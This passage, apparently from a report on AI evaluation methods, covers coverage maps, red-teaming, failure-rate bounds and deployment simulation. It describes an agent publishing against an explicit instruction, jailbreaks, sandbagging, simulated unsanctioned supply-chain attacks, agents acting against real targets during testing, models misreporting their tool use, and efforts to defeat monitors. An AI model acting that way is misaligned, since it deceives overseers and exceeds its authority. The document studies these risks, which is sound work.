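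Hollander has an interest in finding gaps of this kind, because he is the chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells verification tools, and he helped invent the method he recommends. However, he published a script that lets others repeat the count. He saw only the public tests, and OpenAI says it also measures agents' behaviour with internal evaluations, so the true number for these clauses may not be zero. Any internal tests that existed did not catch this behaviour.

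Which clause decided the case is also debatable. An explicit instruction from OpenAI outranks instructions that come with a task, so the general clause was arguably enough. On that reading, the 47 prompts cover the right rule, but mostly in easy cases, where it is clear who has authority. The authority of the contest's instructions was less clear, because OpenAI had told the model to take part, which gave it good reason to follow most of them.

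Counting prompts reveals little about how good the tests are. A short conversation about delegated authority might not have exposed a failure that appeared only after hours of work. Still, it is useful to know before a release that a risk has no test prompts, and nobody has to foresee the incident to find that out.

### Coverage maps

Coverage is the share of relevant situations or requirements that a set of tests exercises. Hollander's count measures coverage of the Model Spec's clauses. He also proposes a coverage map, which divides possible situations into cells by several characteristics, called dimensions. Testers control some dimensions and can only measure the others. The dimensions in the map below are Hollander's, but the conflicts are illustrative.

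| Dimension | Possible values | Set or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the instruction | The person in charge; the task's own material; unrelated, untrusted content | Set |
| Type of conflict | For example, where to publish, what to delete or how much to spend | Set |
| Reversibility of the action | Reversible; irreversible | Set |
| When the conflict arises | Early, midway or late in the run | Set |
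| How the model gets round the instruction | It exploits a security flaw, splits the action into innocent-looking steps or uses a permitted route for an unintended purpose | Measured |
| Whether the model says what it is doing | Yes; no | Measured |

For each test, software picks a random value for every dimension that testers can set and builds a situation to match. An evaluator independent of the system's normal monitoring then records whether the model obeyed the higher authority, pointed out the conflict or did neither. Testers can see which combinations of values have high failure rates and which they have barely tested.

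The NanoGPT case belongs in the cell for irreversible actions where the task's material conflicts with an explicit instruction about publishing. Hollander gives a related example in which a user asks an agent to prepare a software release without publishing it, but the project's instructions end with the command to publish. A test suite based closely on the NanoGPT incident could easily omit this example.

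OpenAI tested its new safeguards mainly by replaying a small number of situations where the model had already misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. These results are good evidence about the known failures and similar ones. OpenAI also found that when a model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it behaved more safely in use, so the benefit probably extends somewhat beyond the original cases. OpenAI did not publish the failure rates for different kinds of conflict that a coverage map would provide.

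A map can also guide repairs. Developers can create training examples for the weakest cells, then test the model on situations from those cells that were not in its training data. Otherwise they may only be checking whether it has learned those examples.

The number of test runs needed to cover a map grows quickly. With three origins, four types of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three points in the run, a map has 72 cells. Running 50 tests in each takes 3,600 runs, and a model built to work for days may need a long run to reach the "late" cells. Testing with five sets of tools would raise the total to 18,000. Teams will usually have to test some cells heavily and others lightly, so they need to judge which ones matter most.

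### What the lists leave out

Risk inventories most obviously miss events that nobody has imagined. They improve as people study incidents. One of the nine documents added to the MIT repository in December 2025 analyses 499 reported failures of generative AI, and another draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots. Such studies make an organisation less likely to overlook something that has already happened elsewhere. They help less with a new capability, such as the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model.

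Risks in an inventory can also combine, and even the MIT repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs. But firms normally assign an owner and controls to one entry at a time. Suppose the office agent can read outsiders' messages and remember information between tasks. The firm may have sensible controls for both abilities and still miss the possibility that a customer's message in March changes an email the agent sends to someone else in June. STPA can help because analysts examine how information moves through the whole system, but only if they include the agent's memory in their diagram.

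Catalogues often do list slow social effects. The MIT repository includes overreliance on AI, loss of human autonomy and the declining value of human work. But these harms build up over months or years, often without any single event that a test before release could detect. For example, staff who approve the agent's drafts all day may gradually stop reading them. This weakens the approval screen, which the firm's inventory counts as a control against leaks, even though no single email marks the point of failure. A yearly check of how often staff catch planted errors would reveal more than any test at launch.

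People also find new uses for general-purpose systems. Khlaaf recommends describing an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. Khlaaf argues that without one, assessing the risks of a general model is intractable because it has too many possible applications. The firm with the office agent can write such a description, for example by limiting the agent to routine correspondence with existing customers and blocking it from the legal department's files. The developer of the underlying model can't do this for every customer, so its inventory will always be less specific than a careful deployer's.

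OpenAI concluded from its July case that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Hollander accepts that nobody can list every situation, but replies that the map can still be finite. There are endless possible emails, but the office agent has only a few commands that affect the outside world, and STPA gives four ways each can be unsafe. The Model Spec also has a limited number of clauses. A developer can check whether each clause has tests, and investigate any that has none before a release.

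This reply is convincing for failures to follow instructions or stay within a task's limits, which are the failures Hollander has in mind. An ordinary test of what happens when a task's instructions conflict with those of the person in charge would have covered the NanoGPT case. But a finite map includes only the dimensions someone chose. If nobody thinks to include the length of a run, the map can look full even though every test lasts ten minutes. Even a full cell contains many situations, and a model may behave well in the 50 that testers tried and badly in the next. Hollander also says the method does not deal with a model that chooses its behaviour to defeat the testing.

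## Red-team exercises

Red teams, the people or programs that search a system for harmful or unintended behaviour, take their name from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army, which marked the enemy's forces in red. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for people who attack a network to test its defences.

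Red-teamers can base each prompt on the system's last reply. Suppose a tester asks the office agent for the confidential discount list, and the agent refuses but mentions that it has found the file. A fixed test would record the refusal as a pass, while a good red-teamer would ask what else is in the folder. Bengio and colleagues consider this adaptability a key advantage over benchmarks, which use the same questions for every model.

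### Model or product

A bank's customer assistant contains a language model, the bank's instructions, a search of its documents, a filter on the answers and perhaps a tool that can freeze a card. A red team can test the model alone or the whole assistant, and either can look less safe. The filter may stop a harmful answer that the model gives, but the document search may bring in misleading text that the model alone would never have seen.

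Most exercises test a model by itself, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. This keeps the work manageable, but it can't reveal failures in how the model exchanges data with other services. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the whole life of a system, starting with whether the problem needs AI. Few red teams have the authority to ask that, and a team that joins a week before launch has little chance of changing the decision to use AI.

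Outside testers usually have the same access to a model as customers, but developers sometimes give experts a version without its safeguards. CSET suggests including such a version whenever the purpose is to test the safeguards. Suppose the guarded model gives harmful answers to 5 requests in 100. The safeguards make a large difference if the unguarded model gives 80 harmful answers, but almost none if it gives 6. In that case, the model mostly lacks the knowledge to help.

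### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 led to a dispute about which version of a product the testers had used. The testers asked ordinary voters' questions and did not try to trick the chatbots, so the test was closer to an audit than an attack, but red teams face the same problem.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how AI systems answer election questions, and its founder presented interim results in October (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The researchers took questions word for word from Google's suggested searches and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or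 wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. On these questions, a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). This interface lets other companies' software send questions to the model without going through Anthropic's app. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

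Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic describes a banner in Claude that directs users to a nonpartisan voting resource, and a web search that finds current information. Claude learned from a fixed set of data, so it can't know about a recently changed deadline unless it searches. Someone using the developer interface doesn't see the banner, and gets an answer from memory if search is switched off. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* had earlier described different answers from the same Claude model, after a question about climate change sent through the developer interface was refused.

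But if the web version really did about as badly, missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Testers could settle this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. A fault confined to the developer interface would still affect some voters, because other companies build products on that interface and their users can't easily tell which of Anthropic's safeguards are missing.

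Results also depend heavily on how testers choose their questions and count errors. Across all its October questions, including those about candidates and policies, the nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May the company Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The two tests covered different products and questions several months apart, so both figures could be right. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of voting answers "incomplete or outdated". Counting incomplete answers as failures usually raises the failure rate, even if the chatbots said nothing false.

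### Who searches, and how

In open-ended exploration, testers get a system and a loose instruction, such as to find anything harmful. This gives them the best chance of discovering a problem that no inventory lists, but testers who are short of time tend to look for harms that are easy to find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises on chatbots and other language models. It found that some testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, so harder areas may have gone untested.

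Expert testing usually concentrates on one danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. The testers can distinguish a procedure that would work from one that only sounds convincing, and they often have weeks to test a system, compared with an hour for a volunteer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does a lot of this work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. AISI's testers found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards they tried to defeat. However, biologists testing whether a model helps with weapons will probably not notice if it also encourages a lonely user's delusions.

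In automated search, programs write the attacks, often with one model composing messages and another grading the replies. This can try far more messages than people can. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, each of which gets round a model's safety rules for many different requests. The technique succeeded against the best-defended systems.

A large set of attacks can contain little variety. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts, the messages that testers use to provoke harmful replies. One interviewee who had worked with a well-known collection of more than 100 harmful actions found that most were rewordings of the same few. A model could pass thousands of such tests even if they covered only a few dangers.

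Public exercises recruit volunteers from outside the industry. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024:

- The US standards institute NIST was a partner in an online exercise that enrolled 457 US residents. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.
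- At a security conference, a team drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST exercise tested office software that used generative AI. Four companies or other owners had submitted their systems, and the testers looked for six categories of risk.
- Singapore's media regulator worked with partners in nine countries to look for cultural and linguistic bias in nine languages. The results gave it material for new benchmarks.

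Kennedy and colleagues argue that company teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. A volunteer in Jakarta may recognise an insult that a tester in California reads as a compliment. But the NIST volunteers had to produce as many bad outputs as possible, which can reward people for repeating an easy trick. Kennedy and colleagues also don't say how many weaknesses the volunteers found that the developers' teams had missed, a number that would show how much a public exercise adds.

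### Deciding what counts as a finding

After an attack, someone has to decide whether the reply was harmful. This is easy if the office agent has sent the discount list to a customer, but harder if a chatbot has answered a question about explosives with instructions that would never work. An interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". A strict grader would count the reply as a successful attack because the model should have refused, while a lenient one would count only working instructions, so the same replies could give two very different success rates.

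Differences in law and language also make harm harder to judge. One researcher couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a standard collection because he disagreed with their labels. A third asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use harms the eyes. The English reply said it would inevitably ruin the user's sight and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese reply told the user not to worry and to carry on. A grader who read only English would notice the cruel reply but miss the careless advice given to Chinese speakers.

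Large exercises need automated grading because no team can read everything. One interviewee had helped run a competition with more than 2 million chats. But the models used as graders can score the same reply differently on different occasions. Eight of the 22 interviewees included some human checking, and most interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although one pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate.

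These interviews are better evidence about academic research than about the teams inside AI companies, because 15 of the 22 people interviewed were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The problems may still spread, because companies and outside evaluators can reuse published collections of prompts, along with their creators' ideas of what is harmful.

### What a clean result is worth

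A red team that gets a bank's AI assistant to reveal another customer's balance has shown that the weakness exists, but a team that tries for a week and fails has shown only that it couldn't find a way in that time with its particular skills, tools and instructions. CSET describes red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, and warns that people often treat them as a guarantee.

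AISI's results show that what a red team finds can depend on how much time it has. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had for a model released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's red team took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A one-hour exercise would have found the weakness in the early models but missed the one in the later models. Safeguards that take hours to break are still useful, because they will put off casual attackers and give the company more time to notice a determined one.

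Money can similarly limit a red-team exercise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research group FAR.AI, compared four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

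This is much more useful than a report of "no weaknesses found" because it shows how hard the team tried. But an attacker using a method that FAR.AI did not try might break these models for less than $14,000, and a new automated technique could suddenly lower the price. The result is also consistent with AISI's finding of weaknesses in every system, since AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025 and its experts may have spent more on each.

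Red-team results also depend on how many messages a test includes. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 tested a model's reply to a single message. Real conversations are longer, and a user can reveal harmful intentions gradually. The interview study cites an experiment in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. A model that refuses every harmful opening message may therefore still comply with a harmful request later in the conversation. Bengio and colleagues write that results can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and whether the model can use tools. They also note that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

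A red team can partly measure what it misses. Before the exercise, someone who isn't on the team can plant weaknesses in a copy of the system. If the team finds 18 of 20, a clean result on the real system means much more than if it finds 4. AISI has used a related method, an "auditing game", to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. But planted weaknesses resemble ones people already know how to make, so a team may find most of them and still miss a new kind.

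Positive findings also have limits. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that the real target relies on) more often than the company's earlier models did. This shows that the model will do so in at least some circumstances, but not how often it would in ordinary use, where such opportunities may be rarer and the model may have less reason to suspect a test.

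Testing a capable agent can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its testing systems. A red team testing agents therefore has to contain the exercise, and tight containment can make the test less like real use.

### Whether it is for show

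The best-known criticism of AI red-teaming comes from a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues. Red-teaming was then prominent in American policy, and a presidential order on AI mentioned it eight times. The researchers found no agreement on what it involved or how to judge its success. Only three of the six exercises they reviewed had led to specific examples of harmful behaviour being published. They concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They acknowledged that companies might be doing effective work privately.

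Some of this is now out of date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AISI, a government institute with its own specialists, has since tested many systems over several years and reports changes in the effort needed to break them. FAR.AI has tested competing models under the same conditions and expressed the results in dollars. The targets have changed from chatbots that might say something offensive to agents that can attack other people's software. In 2026 AISI also began describing its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems.

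The criticism that companies are too secretive about red-teaming has held up better. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed that there were no established best practices for red-teaming, and they wanted companies to disclose more. A statement that a model "underwent extensive red-teaming" gives outsiders almost nothing to evaluate. Companies have some good reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a working attack would help attackers. But a company can publish how long its red team worked, what access the team had and how many serious weaknesses it found without explaining how to exploit them.

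Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, ranks them by risk, fixes them and verifies that the fixes haven't caused new ones. The organisation doesn't have to fix every problem; a bank might reasonably leave its assistant able to write rude poems and spend the time fixing problems that affect customers' balances.

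There is evidence that red-team findings lead to fixes. According to AISI, its joint biosecurity exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and its work with developers has led to improvements. Researchers at the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots repeatedly before German state elections in 2024. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that this work substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. The researchers had less success with other chatbots because they couldn't get enough data.

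This is enough to reject the claim that all red-teaming is for show, but it doesn't show how often findings lead to fixes or how long the fixes last. AISI and AlgorithmWatch are also describing the effects of their own work, so they have some reason to emphasise successes. Two years after the German tests, Copilot gave wrong or outdated answers to a quarter of the questions about voting logistics in the United States. The tests covered different countries, languages and kinds of error, so the earlier fix may still work, but improving the German safeguards evidently did not guarantee accurate answers for American voters.

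Published fix rates would help if someone checked the fixes. Suppose a red team reports 40 weaknesses and the developer says it has fixed 30, or 75%. The team then retries the attacks for those 30 with slightly different wording, and 10 still work. The developer has fixed only 20 of the 40, and for the other 10 it has probably only taught the model to recognise the original attack. To measure smaller improvements, CSET suggests recording how much testers have to change a successful prompt before it works on the new version of the model.

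A repeat test by a second team would show how much the first one missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 30 weaknesses and the second, working separately, finds 20, of which 15 were also on the first team's list. The second team has found half of the weaknesses on that list, so it has probably found about half of all that exist. Since it found 20, the total would be about 40. Together the teams have found 35, leaving about 5 undiscovered. If only 3 of the second team's 20 were on the first list, the same calculation gives a total of about 200, with about 153 still undiscovered.

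The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Real teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Even so, a small overlap would be strong evidence that the first exercise missed most of the weaknesses. A company could publish the size of the overlap without revealing any attacks.

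## Estimating failure rates before release

A red team can show that a bank's assistant is able to reveal another customer's balance, but the bank also needs to know how often it will do so in ordinary use. Testers usually estimate this rate by running the assistant through many realistic conversations and counting the failures. If they find 20 failures in 10,000 conversations, the rate is probably near 2 in 1,000. If they find none, the same calculation gives a rate of zero, which is hard to believe of a system as complicated as a language model.

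### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be after a test with no failures. Suppose the assistant has the same probability *p* of failing in every conversation, and the conversations are independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't change the odds in another. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

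(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

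Even a very low upper bound on a failure rate can be too loose to be useful. *The First Positive* (2022) applies the rule of three to a test with no false positives in 13,000 trials, which puts the false-positive rate below about 0.023%. But the condition was so rare that the chance of a positive result being correct could still have been anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

Large numbers of users create a similar problem for AI companies. The table assumes a product that handles 100 million conversations a day.

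| Conversations tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. A million conversations without a failure are compatible with 300 failures a day after release, but also with one a year.

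A test's detection floor is the failure rate below which a test of that size will probably find nothing. If a failure occurs at a rate of p per conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance reaches 50% when np is about 0.7, so the floor for a test of a million conversations is roughly 1 in 1.4 million. A test of that size has only about a 9.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, yet at 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day after release.

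### When the calculation doesn't hold

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and AI tests often break this assumption. If testers run 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each, they have a million replies but only 1,000 situations. Suppose the model always fails in one situation out of every 2,000. The test has about a 61% chance of missing that failure. If it does, applying the rule to the million replies would wrongly suggest that the failure rate is at most 3 in a million.

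The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same after release. A new tool, a changed instruction or a different group of users can alter the failure rate, and the bound doesn't apply to the new rate. It is especially unreliable for attackers, because they don't choose their messages at random. Someone who finds a prompt that works will use it again and share it.

The grader also has to recognise every failure. If it recognises only half, the bound after a million apparently clean conversations doubles from 3 in a million to 6 in a million.

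According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several bounds can give an overly pessimistic result. Suppose testers look for ten kinds of failure in the same million conversations and find none. The bound for each kind is 3 in a million, and adding the ten gives 30 in a million. But since none of the conversations contained any of these failures, the bound for all ten kinds together is still 3 in a million.

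### Proving very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots existed. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that software met this requirement.

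They considered an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and a 95% chance of running for about another 53. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy of the program.

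The formula also applies to conversations. After a million conversations without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next million will also have none. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would complete that second million in about 14 minutes.

An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim higher reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins. In other branches of engineering, such confidence can come from a well-understood theory, a simple design or a long series of small changes to a trusted product. Littlewood and Strigini found these sources weaker for software, and they are probably weaker still for language models, whose behaviour developers can't reliably predict by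 examining their internals.

Each repair tends to improve reliability less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. Reliability had increased less than fourfold, while total testing time had increased almost twelvefold. Frequent faults tend to show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired version. The same applies to a retrained model, perhaps more strongly, since retraining can change behaviour unintentionally.

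Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that engineers could by then simulate very long tests, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether the simulated environment and the method of judging the output were trustworthy. They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could prove. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A chatbot is easy to test in bulk because thousands of copies can answer at once, so the weaker points are usually the realism of the conversations and the quality of the grading.

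### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Testers can learn more from a test than the number of failures. A prompt that got a safe reply once might get a dangerous one about once in a thousand attempts. Testers can measure the probability of a dangerous reply by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities the model assigns to words. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

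Their method relies on a pattern in the highest of these probabilities. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the dangerous reply once in 100 million attempts (10⁻⁸), and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Using ten times as many prompts has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the reply once in 100 attempts (10⁻²), and the worst of 100,000 once in 10 (10⁻¹). The researchers transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, and extend it.

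In this example, none of the 1,000 prompts tested worked more than once in 10,000 attempts, but the forecast is for a prompt that works one time in 10.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that was quick to compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside that range could be very wrong.

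An estimate within a factor of ten is still useful if the alternative is a test that found nothing. It can also show a danger that is too rare to notice on any single prompt. If 10,000 people each send a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get one.

But the line depends on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and a forecast for a popular product would have to extrapolate much further. They also assumed that prompts after release would come from the same source as those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

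### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues' replay method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, is an attempt to make a large test resemble real use. It has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
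4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

The third step might reveal a failure that no risk inventory includes. The fifth lets the team check how accurate its forecasts were, which few safety tests allow.

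Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having finished a task. They left out business customers, the developer interface, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore cover ordinary ChatGPT use, and a bank that builds an assistant on the same model could see quite different rates.

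The study compared the simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It checked whether each method correctly predicted if the rate of disallowed content in each of nine categories would rise or fall from one release to the next. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the older tests 7 times.

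Extremist content accounts for part of that gap. The older tests found no failures of this kind in any of the models, so they couldn't predict a direction, which explains three of their six misses. Without those cases, the simulation's lead is smaller, with 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7 for the older tests. It is also smaller over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, where the simulation is right 20 times and the older tests 16.

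A forecast of no change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts matter most in those categories, but the team could identify those categories only after release.

The forecasts for individual categories show both the promise of the method and its problems. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

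| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. The simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lying about tools that anyone assuming no change would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

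OpenAI could not have used all of these forecasts when it decided to release GPT-5.4. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the assumption of no change either.

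### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations over this period. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI may well not have thought to test for something so odd. The team ran its audit only after GPT-5.1 was released, but the audit would have caught the behavior beforehand.

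This result is encouraging, but it is a single success on an easy case. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and the audit might have missed a behaviour a hundred times rarer.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Instead it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A manager reading the forecast could reasonably have decided that the problem was nearly solved.

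To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, and they had to come from the replay itself because the users' messages were now exactly right. The team suspects that it had generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this. It calculates that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect replay. Forecasts for a later model would show whether the fix worked.

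### How rare a behaviour the audit can find

An audit for unknown behaviours can miss behaviours much more common than the rule of three's upper bound. After GPT-5.4's release, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 230,000, but the researchers claimed only that they could exclude new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000.

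They were more cautious for two reasons. They assumed that the auditor would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, since one strange reply among 700,000 is easy to overlook. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, any of which might be missed by chance. To be confident of seeing at least ten examples of each behaviour, they needed it to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average.

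A behaviour that occurs in just under 3 in 100,000 conversations could occur nearly 3,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI says its simulation can measure known behaviours down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Replaying agents and public conversations

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. The researchers couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the harm they were trying to predict.

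Another model simulated the tools. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To test how realistic the simulations were, a separate model acted as judge, comparing pairs of real and simulated sessions and trying to pick the real one. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

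Simulation addresses a weakness of shadow mode, where an agent's blocked actions have no effect. The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, for which the company had the full code. A deployer with less complete records would probably get a less convincing simulation.

Outside researchers can try the method without a company's private data by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. In a test on 100,000 of these older conversations, forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, which is only a little better than chance. The forecasts may still be good enough to challenge a company that reports an implausibly low failure rate.

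### Evaluation awareness

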